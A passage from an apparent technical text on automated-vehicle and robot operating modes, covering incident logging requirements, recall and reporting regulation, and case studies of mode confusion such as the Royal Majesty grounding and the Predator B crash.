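When the same fault affects every car, the authority to restart passes partly to regulators. In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo to keep off California's freeways after Waymo cars drove into construction zones near Burlingame three times. Another Waymo car had tried to pass a police cruiser that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo recalled its software twice, once because cars entered closed freeway lanes and once because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, even though the officer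 had the authority to decide when they could restart.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, though another press report gave 3,871. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes. It was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault.

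A regulator must then decide what proof of repair to accept. In Texas, a company certifies that it has corrected the problem and explains how, and officials must promptly lift the suspension. State law does not require an independent test. If a company contests a suspension and the state fails to hold a hearing within 60 days of its final decision, the authorisation returns automatically. Like a reset that also restarts a machine, this rule lets vehicles return to service without anyone confirming that they are safe.

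An earlier Waymo recall shows the risk of relying on a company's certificate. Waymo recalled software that let its cars pass stopped school buses, and said the correction was fully deployed by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On 6 November 2026 the agency began examining whether the correction had worked. More driving and closer attention could explain some of the later reports, so the count does not prove that the correction failed. A regulator could find out sooner whether a correction works by requiring the company to pass a test that recreates the original failure, with a real bus and its stop arm out, before the fleet returns to full service.

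## Records and analysis after an incident

Regulators checking a repair and courts deciding whether a driver had accepted control depend on what the robot recorded at the time. Witnesses can describe how the robot moved but can rarely tell which mode it was in.

### From questions to a log entry

Five questions determine what a log has to contain.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Which mode was active? | The mode before and after each change, with the time |
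| What triggered each transition? | The event, and the sensor reading or command behind it |
| Who accepted control? | The person's name or role, and the times of the request, the acceptance and the transfer |
| Who believed what? | What each screen, lamp and alarm showed, and which alerts people acknowledged |
| Did the robot keep to the limits of the mode? | The limits in force, with speed and position |

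A log can show what a person had the chance to know, but investigators need interviews to learn what the person believed.

The minimum entry also needs the software version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change, so if an engineer tries to reproduce an accident on newer software, the results may not apply to the robot as it was when the accident happened. Each system should also record how far its clock differs from a common reference. If the clock at a remote operator's desk runs two seconds behind the robot's, the combined log can show the operator accepting control before the robot requested it.

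An investigator can test a log for gaps, because the mode after one change must match the mode before the next. If one entry shows the hospital robot entering degraded operation and the next shows it leaving normal operation, at least one entry is missing. The test misses a gap if the lost entries cancel out, such as a switch to degraded operation and the return from it. Numbering the entries consecutively exposes that gap.

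### A failed handover, entry by entry

In this invented example, a car is driving itself at 90 km/h (25 m/s) when it detects a closed lane 350 m ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 78 m to stop, so the driver has 10.9 seconds after the detection to accept control. If the driver has not accepted by then, the car should stop by itself.

| Seconds | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Closed lane detected at 350 m; mode: normal operation |
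| 0.3 | Takeover request, by light and sound |
| 6.2 | Readiness check failed: driver looking down |
| 6.5 | Hand on the wheel for 0.4 seconds; software registers acceptance |
| 6.9 | Software stops steering and braking; mode: takeover |
| 7.0 | Screen shows that the driver is in control |
| 12.9 | Driver brakes hard |
| 14.3 | Car hits the barrier at 49 km/h |

Without the entry at 6.2 seconds, the log would show a driver who accepted control with about 178 m left, more than twice the distance needed for a gentle stop, and did nothing for six seconds. An investigator would reasonably blame the driver.

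With the entry restored, the main finding is a faulty handover. The software had just registered that the driver was not ready, yet it treated a brief touch of the wheel as acceptance. If the software had kept control, the car would have begun to brake at 10.9 seconds and stopped before the barrier. The driver still ignored a warning for six seconds, but a fallback state is meant to handle that situation.

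The test for gaps would not reveal the missing entry for the readiness check, because the check does not change the mode. Numbering the entries consecutively would reveal a deleted entry, but not one that the software never wrote. A safer design makes the readiness result a required field in the transfer entry, so that anyone reading the log can see if it is empty.

### Recorders in road vehicles

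Cars can carry two recorders. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving keeps a record of when the automation was active and what it did. Doherty (2021) quotes the United Nations framework for these recorders, under which the data should help establish the cause of a crash and the status of the driving system and the driver.

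The newer system already applies to automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157. For automated driving in general, UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends time-stamped entries for events that include:

- switching a feature on or off;
- leaving its operational design domain;
- a fallback response.

The system also stores a continuous series of data on the vehicle's motion and sensors when an event such as a collision triggers it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has moved this guidance into an annex of Regulation 185, which is not yet in force.

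The draft regulation also makes camera images compulsory. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft, sets the recording interval from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise accident, images from that interval would have shown the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and the Cruise car moving off again, but would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop.

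The interval is less useful for a handover. In the example above, the images would begin at 7.3 seconds, just after the software had released control. The separate time stamps would show when the driver took over, but an investigator would also need the readiness result to see why the transfer was wrong.

The image resolution that investigators need was still an unresolved question in June 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a conference abstract. Recording everything the car senses would produce too much data, so the visual record will probably come mainly from cameras.

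There was a similar dispute over the sampling rate of ordinary crash recorders. In March 2026 the UN working group chose ten samples a second over two. GlobalAutoRegs reports that manufacturers objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the detail to reconstruct accidents. At 90 km/h a car moves 12.5 m between samples at the lower rate and 2.5 m at the higher one. The higher rate is worth the trouble, since a delay like the one-second pause in Uber's software would span only two or three samples at the lower rate.

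The group had not decided whether the automated driving recorder should also store near misses. If it does not, a bad handover that avoids a crash only by luck will leave time stamps but no images, so engineers will have less to learn from until someone is hurt.

TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the emerging UN rules require manufacturers to ensure that relevant data is kept for a defined period. That period should reflect how long people have to bring a claim. In England and Wales an injured person usually has three years, and in 2022 the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission jointly recommended keeping the data for 39 months.

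### What ships must record

The MASS Code's minimum of 30 days is much shorter. A ship at 14 knots covers about 10,000 nautical miles in that time, so on a longer voyage it could overwrite its records from the first days before it arrives. This does little harm after a collision, when somebody can save the data at once, but it is a greater problem if a surveyor discovers in port that a sensor began to drift six weeks earlier.

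IMO also expects every ship under the Code to carry a voyage data recorder, the maritime equivalent of an aircraft's black box. The older rules require cargo ships to carry one only from 3,000 gross tonnage, whereas the Code starts at 500. These recorders store data such as radar images, rudder orders and conversation on the bridge, and include a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks. On an uncrewed ship, the bridge microphone will record very little, so investigators will have to use the software's log to find out why the ship turned.

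The navigation chapter in a draft of the Code had a more specific rule. It would have required the ship to automatically store every period of degraded operation and every fallback response, with the times, both on board and at the remote centre as appropriate. The rule was in square brackets, which mark wording still under discussion. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, an association of ship classification societies, proposed deleting it. They considered it redundant given the Code's general provisions on data logging and remote centres.

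Chapter 16 of the adopted Code has no rule on logging degraded or fallback periods, because the proposal to delete it succeeded. The sponsors of the deletion have a fair case that the general provision already covers these periods, since nobody can reconstruct an operation completely without knowing when the ship was degraded. But the provision doesn't mention them, so an owner who relies on IMO's wide definition of normal operation could leave degraded periods unmarked.

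The lost rule also mattered for the second copy of the data, which the remote centre holds. Under the adopted text, the centre should keep the data it uses, produces, sends or receives in tamper-proof storage. If a ship enters its fallback state because the connection has failed, the centre receives nothing to store. The ship should send the missing entries when the connection returns. The Code does not state this explicitly, but an owner can include it in the design.

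The four sponsors also suggested giving port and coastal states access to the logs on request. IMO kept a narrower wording that covers the ship's flag administration and marine investigation authorities. Under this provision, a port has no right to an arriving ship's log, even to check whether the ship spent the previous night in a fallback state.

### The 30-second rule

A last-second handover can also hide the automation's part in a crash from regulators. In June 2022, NHTSA described 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit stationary vehicles at emergency scenes. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

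The American crash-reporting order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, keeps such crashes in the statistics. A company must consider a crash for reporting if automation was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order covers automated driving and driver assistance that controls steering and speed together. The hypothetical car above gave up control 7.4 seconds before impact, so its crash would meet the 30-second condition.

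The rule can cover a crash that the automation didn't cause. For example, a driver may take over smoothly, drive well for 25 seconds and then be hit by somebody else, all within the period. Including such crashes is reasonable because analysts can set aside irrelevant reports, whereas a relevant crash that nobody reported would be missing from their data.

Some evidence also supports a longer period. Drivers in a study by Merat and colleagues took more than 30 seconds to steer steadily again after a handover, so a crash 35 seconds after a handover could still result from it. A 60-second period would include such crashes, but it would also produce more irrelevant reports.

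In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for companies to report the most serious crashes from one day to five. In 2026 it asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval of the reporting requirements for three years. American agencies need this approval to collect information from the public. NHTSA says the revised requirements reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety.

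Reports filed under the order cannot alone be used to calculate reliable crash rates, because the order does not require companies to report how far each feature has driven in each mode. Ten reported crashes could have occurred over a million kilometres or a hundred million.

### Reporting duties in Europe and Britain

Factory robots come under different laws. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires machines whose safety software can change its own behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep those data for one year, and records of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Authorities may use these data and records only to check whether the machine conforms to the regulation, so an injured worker's lawyer cannot count on seeing them.

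The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a duty to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after it learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
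| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days in most cases |

The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is valuable for robots because a well-meant software update soon after an accident can erase the behaviour that caused it. Providers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

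Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to road vehicles, ships' equipment or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The same injury could therefore trigger different reports depending on whether a driverless car or a factory carrier caused it.

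Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for statutory inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised vehicles. They investigate to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. Air and rail investigators work on the same principle. An engineer is more likely to admit choosing a bad threshold if the person asking is not preparing a prosecution. The inspectors can enter premises and obtain evidence, so they do not have to rely on the company's goodwill. They will have no such incidents to investigate until the government authorises the first self-driving vehicles.

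UN rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition (its fallback state) but fails to. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the rules do not require a report under this heading if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. For example, a car that stopped on a level crossing would have reached its fallback state, and the stop might go unreported unless a collision followed.

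### What to analyse in each mode

Most of these laws specify what companies must record or report but let them choose how to analyze an incident. Which method is useful depends on the robot's operating mode.

During normal operation, engineers should look for trends in the records. Suppose a robot changes mode 20 times per 1,000 hours on average, and then 34 times in the next 1,000. If the changes are independent, chance alone would produce a count that high only about 0.3% of the time, so an engineer should look for a cause. In a fleet of 200 such robots, though, chance would produce a count that high about once every 2,000 hours of operation per robot. The engineer can check whether the same robot has a high count again, and whether its mode changes share a trigger or a location.

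*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that aggregate measures can obscure rare failures and unsafe behaviour during tasks that a robot completes. A fleet's thousand successful deliveries may include 12 in which a robot drove too close to a patient. Trend analysis will matter more for cars under Regulation 185 because, according to UNECE, its drafters rely more on safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs describes guidance that includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences.

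**After a robot operates in a degraded mode, reviewers should examine the decision to continue.** They should judge it by the information available to people and software at the time. If the cargo ship with a fogged camera slows to its 8-knot limit, relies on a working radar and is then hit by a speeding ferry, continuing may still have been right. If its log shows that it travelled at 11 knots for 20 minutes, it broke the limit even though no accident followed. The second case is the better warning, but reviewers who look only at accidents would miss it.

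An emergency stop calls for two separate inquiries, one into the danger that made somebody press the button and one into how the machine stopped. Suppose a warehouse carrier travelling at 2 m/s should stop within 2 m but takes 3 m. Its brakes may have slowed it at 0.67 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², or they may have worked properly after a half-second delay. A record of the carrier's speed would distinguish the two faults. With weak brakes, the speed starts to fall at once and reaches zero after 3 seconds. With a delay, it stays at 2 m/s for half a second and reaches zero after 2.5 seconds. A technician who has only the stopping distance might replace good brakes and leave the delay in the software. The same comparison works for protective stops and for fallback states that end in a standstill.

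After a takeover, the investigator should reconstruct the handover from the first sign of trouble to the moment the person had effective control. This involves comparing the robot's log with the operator's screen recording and asking what an attentive person could have done at each step. In the closed-lane example, the investigator should ask why the software accepted the touch on the wheel as well as why the driver looked down.

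### The ethical black box

Researchers have proposed recorders for robots that transport rules don't cover. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a particular decision. They compared robotics with aviation, where people trust aircraft partly because independent investigators examine accidents openly.

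*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris, Salvini and Jirotka, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. A common format would let one investigator read logs from different makers' robots, which matters in places such as a care home that uses several brands.

A recorder is of little use without people who know how to investigate. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues therefore proposed an investigation process as well as a recorder, and planned to test it on staged accidents, with volunteers playing the people involved. A care robot suits such a trial because its accidents often happen in private. If a resident is found on the floor, the robot may have tripped her, failed to notice her fall or arrived afterwards to help.

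Webb and colleagues tried one part of this process in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021). In online interviews, participants imagined finding someone who had been hurt near a robot that might have malfunctioned, then said what they would do and what they thought had happened. The method produces the kind of testimony that a log lacks, including witnesses' mistaken guesses about what the robot was doing. It cannot show how accurately people remember a real accident, because the participants were calm and knew that nobody was injured.

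The proposal goes well beyond current law, since no rule described here requires a general recorder in every home or hospital robot. A full ethical black box may also be more than a simple robot needs. For a linen cart, investigators could answer most of the five questions from the mode log and sensor data from the minute before each stop.

### Privacy, cost and control of the data

A recorder that identifies who held command also records people at work, and a care robot's camera records the people it cares for in bed. The EU rules for ordinary crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, avoid much of this privacy problem by excluding the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. These exclusions are sensible for studying how hard cars brake, but investigators cannot establish who accepted control from a log that omits times and people.

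Under UNECE's guidance on the automated driving recorder, in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle with manual controls should show on its own display when somebody switched a feature on or off, while data protection rules restrict access to the time stamps. A hospital could similarly log staff under codes such as "porter 14" and keep the list of names elsewhere, for use only after an incident. Images need tighter limits, so a robot can overwrite them every few minutes unless a stop, a contact or a takeover triggers a save.

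The cost of storage is a good reason not to keep all video, but owners can afford to keep a mode log for as long as anyone may bring a claim. One camera recording at 5 megabits a second produces 54 gigabytes a day, or 1.6 terabytes in 30 days. Fourteen seconds of that video take less than 9 megabytes. If a mode entry takes 500 bytes and a robot writes 200 a day, a year's log takes about 37 megabytes.

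The hardest problem is that manufacturers, who may have caused the accident, often store the logs on their own servers and may be the only people who can interpret them. After the Cruise accident, regulators depended on the company to show them the whole video. UNECE would require access through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. This would let investigators read the log without the manufacturer's private tools, but it would not let them check that the log is complete.

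Engineers can make later changes to the log detectable by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Altering one entry then breaks the match with all that follow. A company with full control of the log could still recalculate every code, so the robot should regularly send the latest code to somebody outside the company, such as an insurer or a regulator. This also protects privacy and trade secrets, because the outsider never sees the log itself.

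These codes cannot reveal an event that the software failed to record. Finding such gaps requires a test before approval, in which an inspector stages a failed handover and checks that each step appears in the log.

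## Failures caused by modes left implicit

A log can record a mode change only if somebody has defined the modes and the software can tell them apart. Leaving a mode implicit can cause four kinds of failure, each with its own remedy.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Silent transition | The machine changes mode and nobody notices | Cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995 |
| Changed meaning | The same control does something else in another mode | Predator B drone near Nogales, 2006 |
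| Missing mode | No rule covers the situation | Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023 |
| Unassigned authority | Nobody has settled whose command counts | Waymo's recalls of November 2026 |

### Mode confusion

Silent transitions and changed meanings both lead to mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about the machine's mode. Nadine Sarter and David Woods examined the problem in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), using surveys of airline pilots and simulator studies, one of them with 20 pilots.

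Earlier research had mostly dealt with devices such as text editors, which change mode only when the user tells them to. A user who forgets the current mode types a command and gets the wrong result. An autopilot can also change mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. Sarter and Woods argued that this makes another error possible, in which the pilot fails to act because nothing seems to have changed.

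Most of the pilots' problems in the simulator occurred in unusual situations with little time to respond, such as an aborted take-off. Many revealed gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked. Twenty pilots are too few to show how often such errors happen on real flights, but these were experienced professionals, so more practice alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

### A silent transition on the Royal Majesty

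At noon on 9 June 1995 the Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind and current.

Nobody noticed for more than 33 hours. At 10:25 the next evening, the ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket, 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. There were no injuries, but NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

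The receiver signalled the change in four ways, none of which alerted the crew.

| Signal | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps lasting one second | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console |
| The letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen | Officers copied the coordinates without noticing the letters |
| A mark in the data showing that the position was invalid | The autopilot's software did not check the mark |
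| A switch that could set off an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm |

The invalid mark failed because two manufacturers made different assumptions. Raytheon, which built the receiver, expected other equipment to read the mark, while STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellite data to send empty fields or stop transmitting.

The officers relied instead on an alarm that had warned them of poor GPS data before. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 m. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they stayed almost identical while the true error grew to 17 miles.

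The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, but the autopilot could use only one source at a time and never compared Loran-C with GPS. Near Bermuda, the two normally differed by up to a mile, so a comparison alarm might have needed a threshold of two miles. The ship drifted off course at an average of half a knot, so such an alarm would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

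The officers also missed evidence outside the ship. They plotted the position by hand every hour, but took the coordinates from the faulty source. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar and assumed it marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was probably another buoy about 17 miles to the west. The second officer told the master he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. Somebody had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of 3 m, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

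The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as a probable cause, along with poor training, faults in the design and procedures, and the second officer's inaction. Dead reckoning was an explicit, labeled mode of the receiver, but the main console looked the same before and after the receiver switched to it. STN Atlas said nobody had told it the receiver would make this switch. Designers therefore need to define modes for the whole machine, including parts from other suppliers.

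### A changed meaning near Nogales

Before dawn on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards (90 m) of a house. The drone had a wingspan of 20 m and could weigh up to 4.5 tonnes. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

The drone's control station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), one lever's function depended on whether the console was used for flying or for the camera.

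| Lever position | When the console controls the camera | When the console controls the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the camera's iris | Opens the fuel valve |
| Middle | Locks the iris | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine |
| Back | Narrows the iris | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag |

During the flight, the pilot's console froze and he transferred control to the camera console. The checklist required him to match the levers on the two consoles first, but he did not consult it. The camera console's lever was in the middle, its usual position, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

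The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main screen was not showing engine data, and every fault triggered the same warning tone. He found it hard to tell whether this console had frozen too. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

Instead, he sent the drone into its lost-link mode, in which it follows a preset route until the data link returns. This mode depended on a working engine. Without one, the drone sank too low for the ground station to reach it by radio.

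The NTSB identified the skipped checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor as the probable cause. Unresolved console lockups also contributed. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, identifies many underlying errors that the NTSB report did not address. Much of the blame lies with the lever, because the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone had shut down in 2004 after a change of operating position, although that crew restarted it.

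A lock could prevent the transfer of control until the levers on the two consoles match, a check that the checklist leaves to the crew. In Heitmeyer's notation, control should pass on @T(transfer requested) WHEN (levers match). Designers proposed such a lock after the crash, but the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. The lock should compare the second lever with the actual state of the fuel valve, since a frozen console may report an old setting. Giving the camera a separate control would remove the ambiguity about what the lever does.

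### A missing mode or a failed detection

The Predator's software had a definite response to the lever in both roles. When a mode is missing, the designers have specified no suitable response. The clearest example is the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, because it had no mode that kept it still after every collision.

Official filings suggest that Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes had a cause other than an implicit mode, although they look like another example of this failure. Waymo had already recalled its software for a similar fault in June 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had entered construction zones six times around Phoenix in April and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area in May.

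In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes its cars' entry into freeway construction zones to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that enters the zone to avoid another hazard may rank two rules in the wrong order, while one that fails to recognise the zone may have a suitable rule that it never applies.

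The November recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), also refers to "improperly recognizing" closed lanes. The filings therefore do not show that Waymo lacked a mode for construction zones, and adding such a mode would not help a car that cannot detect when to enter it.

### Whose command counts

Road crews and police officers can override the ordinary rules of the road, and a driverless car must recognise when they do. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November.

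The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were running a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it. The officer uses no sign or cone, so drivers have to infer the instruction from the patrol car's movement. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

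After California's freeway ban, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and filed its two recalls the next day.

Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days among 4,488 cars is about one per 16,000 car-days. The rate is probably higher for cars that use freeways. None of the incidents caused a collision, but road workers behind a row of cones depend on drivers to stay out of the closed lane.

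The other recall, over manual traffic control, did follow a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

An NHTSA crash report describes a collision in Austin in May 2026, which may be the same one. A Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, entered after the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with another car. It is unclear from the summary whether an officer had waved it forward.

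A car should obey an officer's order to stop until an authorised person withdraws the order, even if the officer is out of sight. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that failed to hold a similar stop. They stopped for a school bus and then set off before it had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm.

Hogan also asks what happens if police direct a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed. Since the California ban, an officer could easily give a Waymo such an order by mistake. The company needs to decide in advance whether the officer's order or the ban takes priority. The car could stop where it blocks the least traffic while remote staff explain the restriction to the officer, who may know of an emergency that justifies an exception.

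### The argument for explicit modes

These cases support a general argument:

1. The people in charge of a robot can act safely only if they know what it may do, whose commands it will follow and who must act next.
2. These facts change with the robot's condition.
3. People cannot reliably work out that condition by watching the robot.
4. Designers can settle these facts in advance and make the robot display them.
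5. Designers should therefore define each condition in which these facts differ, and each transition between conditions.

The Royal Majesty case strongly supports the third premise, because the ship's map display showed it on course for more than a day after the receiver had changed mode. The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because designers cannot foresee every condition. The argument also does not show that defining a mode is enough. At Nogales, there was a written procedure for the transfer, but nothing forced the pilot to follow it.

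**More modes can cause more confusion.** A machine with n modes has n(n − 1) possible changes between them, or 20 for five modes and 90 for ten. Sarter and Woods warned designers against adding modes without helping people keep track of them.

A condition still exists even if nobody has named it. For example, people near the MiR250 have to deal with its emergency stop, although the key has no position for it. Designers can limit the number of modes by merging any two that have the same limits, commander, next duty and record. They can also show each person only what that person needs. A firefighter has to know whether the vehicle may move and how to stop it, but can ignore the difference between two kinds of automated driving.

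*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely operated robots on rough ground, describes four ways of dividing control between a person and a robot: direct teleoperation (in which the operator controls every movement), safeguarded teleoperation, shared control and supervised autonomy. It presents these as points on a continuum, because real systems often blend them and shift authority with the terrain and the operator's workload.

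Suppose a robot combines the operator's steering command h with its own command r as u = αh + (1 − α)r, where α ranges from 0 to 1. It would be arbitrary to say that the operator is driving at α = 0.51 but not at 0.49.

However, α measures only influence. If the robot tips over at α = 0.5, an investigator still has to know who was responsible for stopping it. The designer can keep the continuous blend and assign responsibility separately. For example, the operator could become responsible when α rises above 0.6 and remain so until it falls below 0.4. As in ThriftyDAgger, the gap between the two thresholds prevents repeated switching.

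Feng and colleagues also propose measuring how far the operator and the robot disagree about whether terrain is passable, partly to decide when to reallocate authority. Reallocating authority is a transition, so even a continuum needs some explicit boundaries. Their objection does show that a label such as "shared control" is too vague for an operator, who should also see the current value of α.

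A written mode can give false assurance. Staff may relax because the manual describes a safe response to a closed lane, even though the car cannot reliably recognise one. Designers can address this only by tying each mode to a condition that the robot can detect in tests.

California's freeway ban is a crude example of such a condition. It is much easier to apply than a rule that depends on recognizing a row of cones, which a car may misread, because the car's map shows whether a road is a freeway. But the ban also prevents all the trips the cars could have made safely on open freeways.

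**Fixed modes may work poorly for learned, general-purpose robots.** A conventional robot has separate functions that a designer can list and switch off. A household robot that has learned hundreds of tasks through a single neural network may have no such separate functions. If its camera is scratched, nobody can tell from the design which tasks it can still do safely.

Some parts of a mode still work for this robot. Separate safety software can limit its speed, force and working area during any task, and the owner can specify who may command it. Its remaining abilities are harder to define. Engineers can blur the camera image in tests and measure which tasks fail, but the results may not hold for untested tasks. Designers of such robots should therefore set broad limits on movement and let people add tasks only after testing them in each mode.

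### Checking every event

The check used for the hospital robot requires a result for every pair of mode and event. It also works for an invented example in which a police officer controlling a junction has ordered a driverless car to stop.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A lorry hides the officer | The car stays stopped |
| The cross traffic clears | The car stays stopped |
| The traffic light turns green | The car stays stopped |
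| The officer waves the car forward | The car returns to normal operation |
| The car has not seen the officer for 30 seconds | The car stays stopped; remote staff look for the officer |

A designer who lists only the events that change the mode would leave out most of this table, including the lorry. The rule in the last row prevents the car from waiting indefinitely for an officer who has left. It also creates more work for remote staff, who had a backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

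### Searching for confusing transitions

A complete table can still confuse people because it describes the machine but not what its operator believes. To check both, engineers can write one state machine for the equipment and a simpler one for the operator's understanding of it. Model-checking software then tries every possible sequence of events and reports any after which the two no longer match.

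John Rushby demonstrated the method in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), with one example taken from a simulated flight of an MD-88 airliner. The autopilot had begun to level off at the chosen altitude when the crew adjusted the rate of climb. The adjustment cancelled the levelling-off, and the aircraft climbed past the altitude. Rushby's software found the mismatch automatically.

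Software that compares a model of the equipment with a model of the officer's beliefs would easily have found the problem on the Royal Majesty. Suppose the equipment model has two modes, satellite navigation and dead reckoning, and the officer model switches to dead reckoning only after an alarm that the officer can hear. When the antenna cable fails, the equipment model switches to dead reckoning but the officer model does not, so the software finds the mismatch after one step. Connecting the external alarm would remove the mismatch if somebody were close enough to hear it.

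The result of testing a design depends on how well the engineers have modelled the operator. Operators forget things, and a new officer may understand the equipment differently from an experienced one. Engineers can build several models, including one of an operator who has skipped the checklist, and test the design against each.

### Showing the mode to everyone affected

After the Royal Majesty accident, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also concluded that officers should have been able to see the status of critical equipment on or from the main console. For the Predator, the NTSB asked for warnings ranked by urgency. Because staff learn to dismiss frequent alarms, designers should reserve loud ones for changes that require someone to act.

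People other than the pilot or officer often need to know a robot's mode. When the Predator's engine stopped, the drone switched to its battery and saved power by shutting down its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height. Air traffic controllers could no longer identify the drone. It then glided below its reserved airspace, which began at 14,000 feet (4,300 m), and the pilot did not tell the controllers.

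The NTSB recommended that the transponder keep working after an engine failure. Designers of other robots should take the same precaution, because a mode display is of little use if it loses power in the fault it is meant to signal. The outside lamps that show a driverless car's mode, for example, need a backup power supply.

### Four modes on a German hard shoulder

Engineers can also start from the harm that a wrong transition could cause. Companies usually keep such hazard analyses secret, but the German project aFAS published one in full. It developed an unmanned protective vehicle to follow a work vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway, so that nobody would be inside if traffic hit it. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes four modes.

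| Mode | What the vehicle does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person drives it | Ordinary driving |
| Safe Halt | It stops or stands still | At the start, between the two automated driving modes, and when the system leaves its limits |
| Follow | It stays about 90 m behind the work vehicle | On the hard shoulder |
| Coupled | It stays about 10 m behind, using motion data sent by radio | Past acceleration and deceleration lanes |

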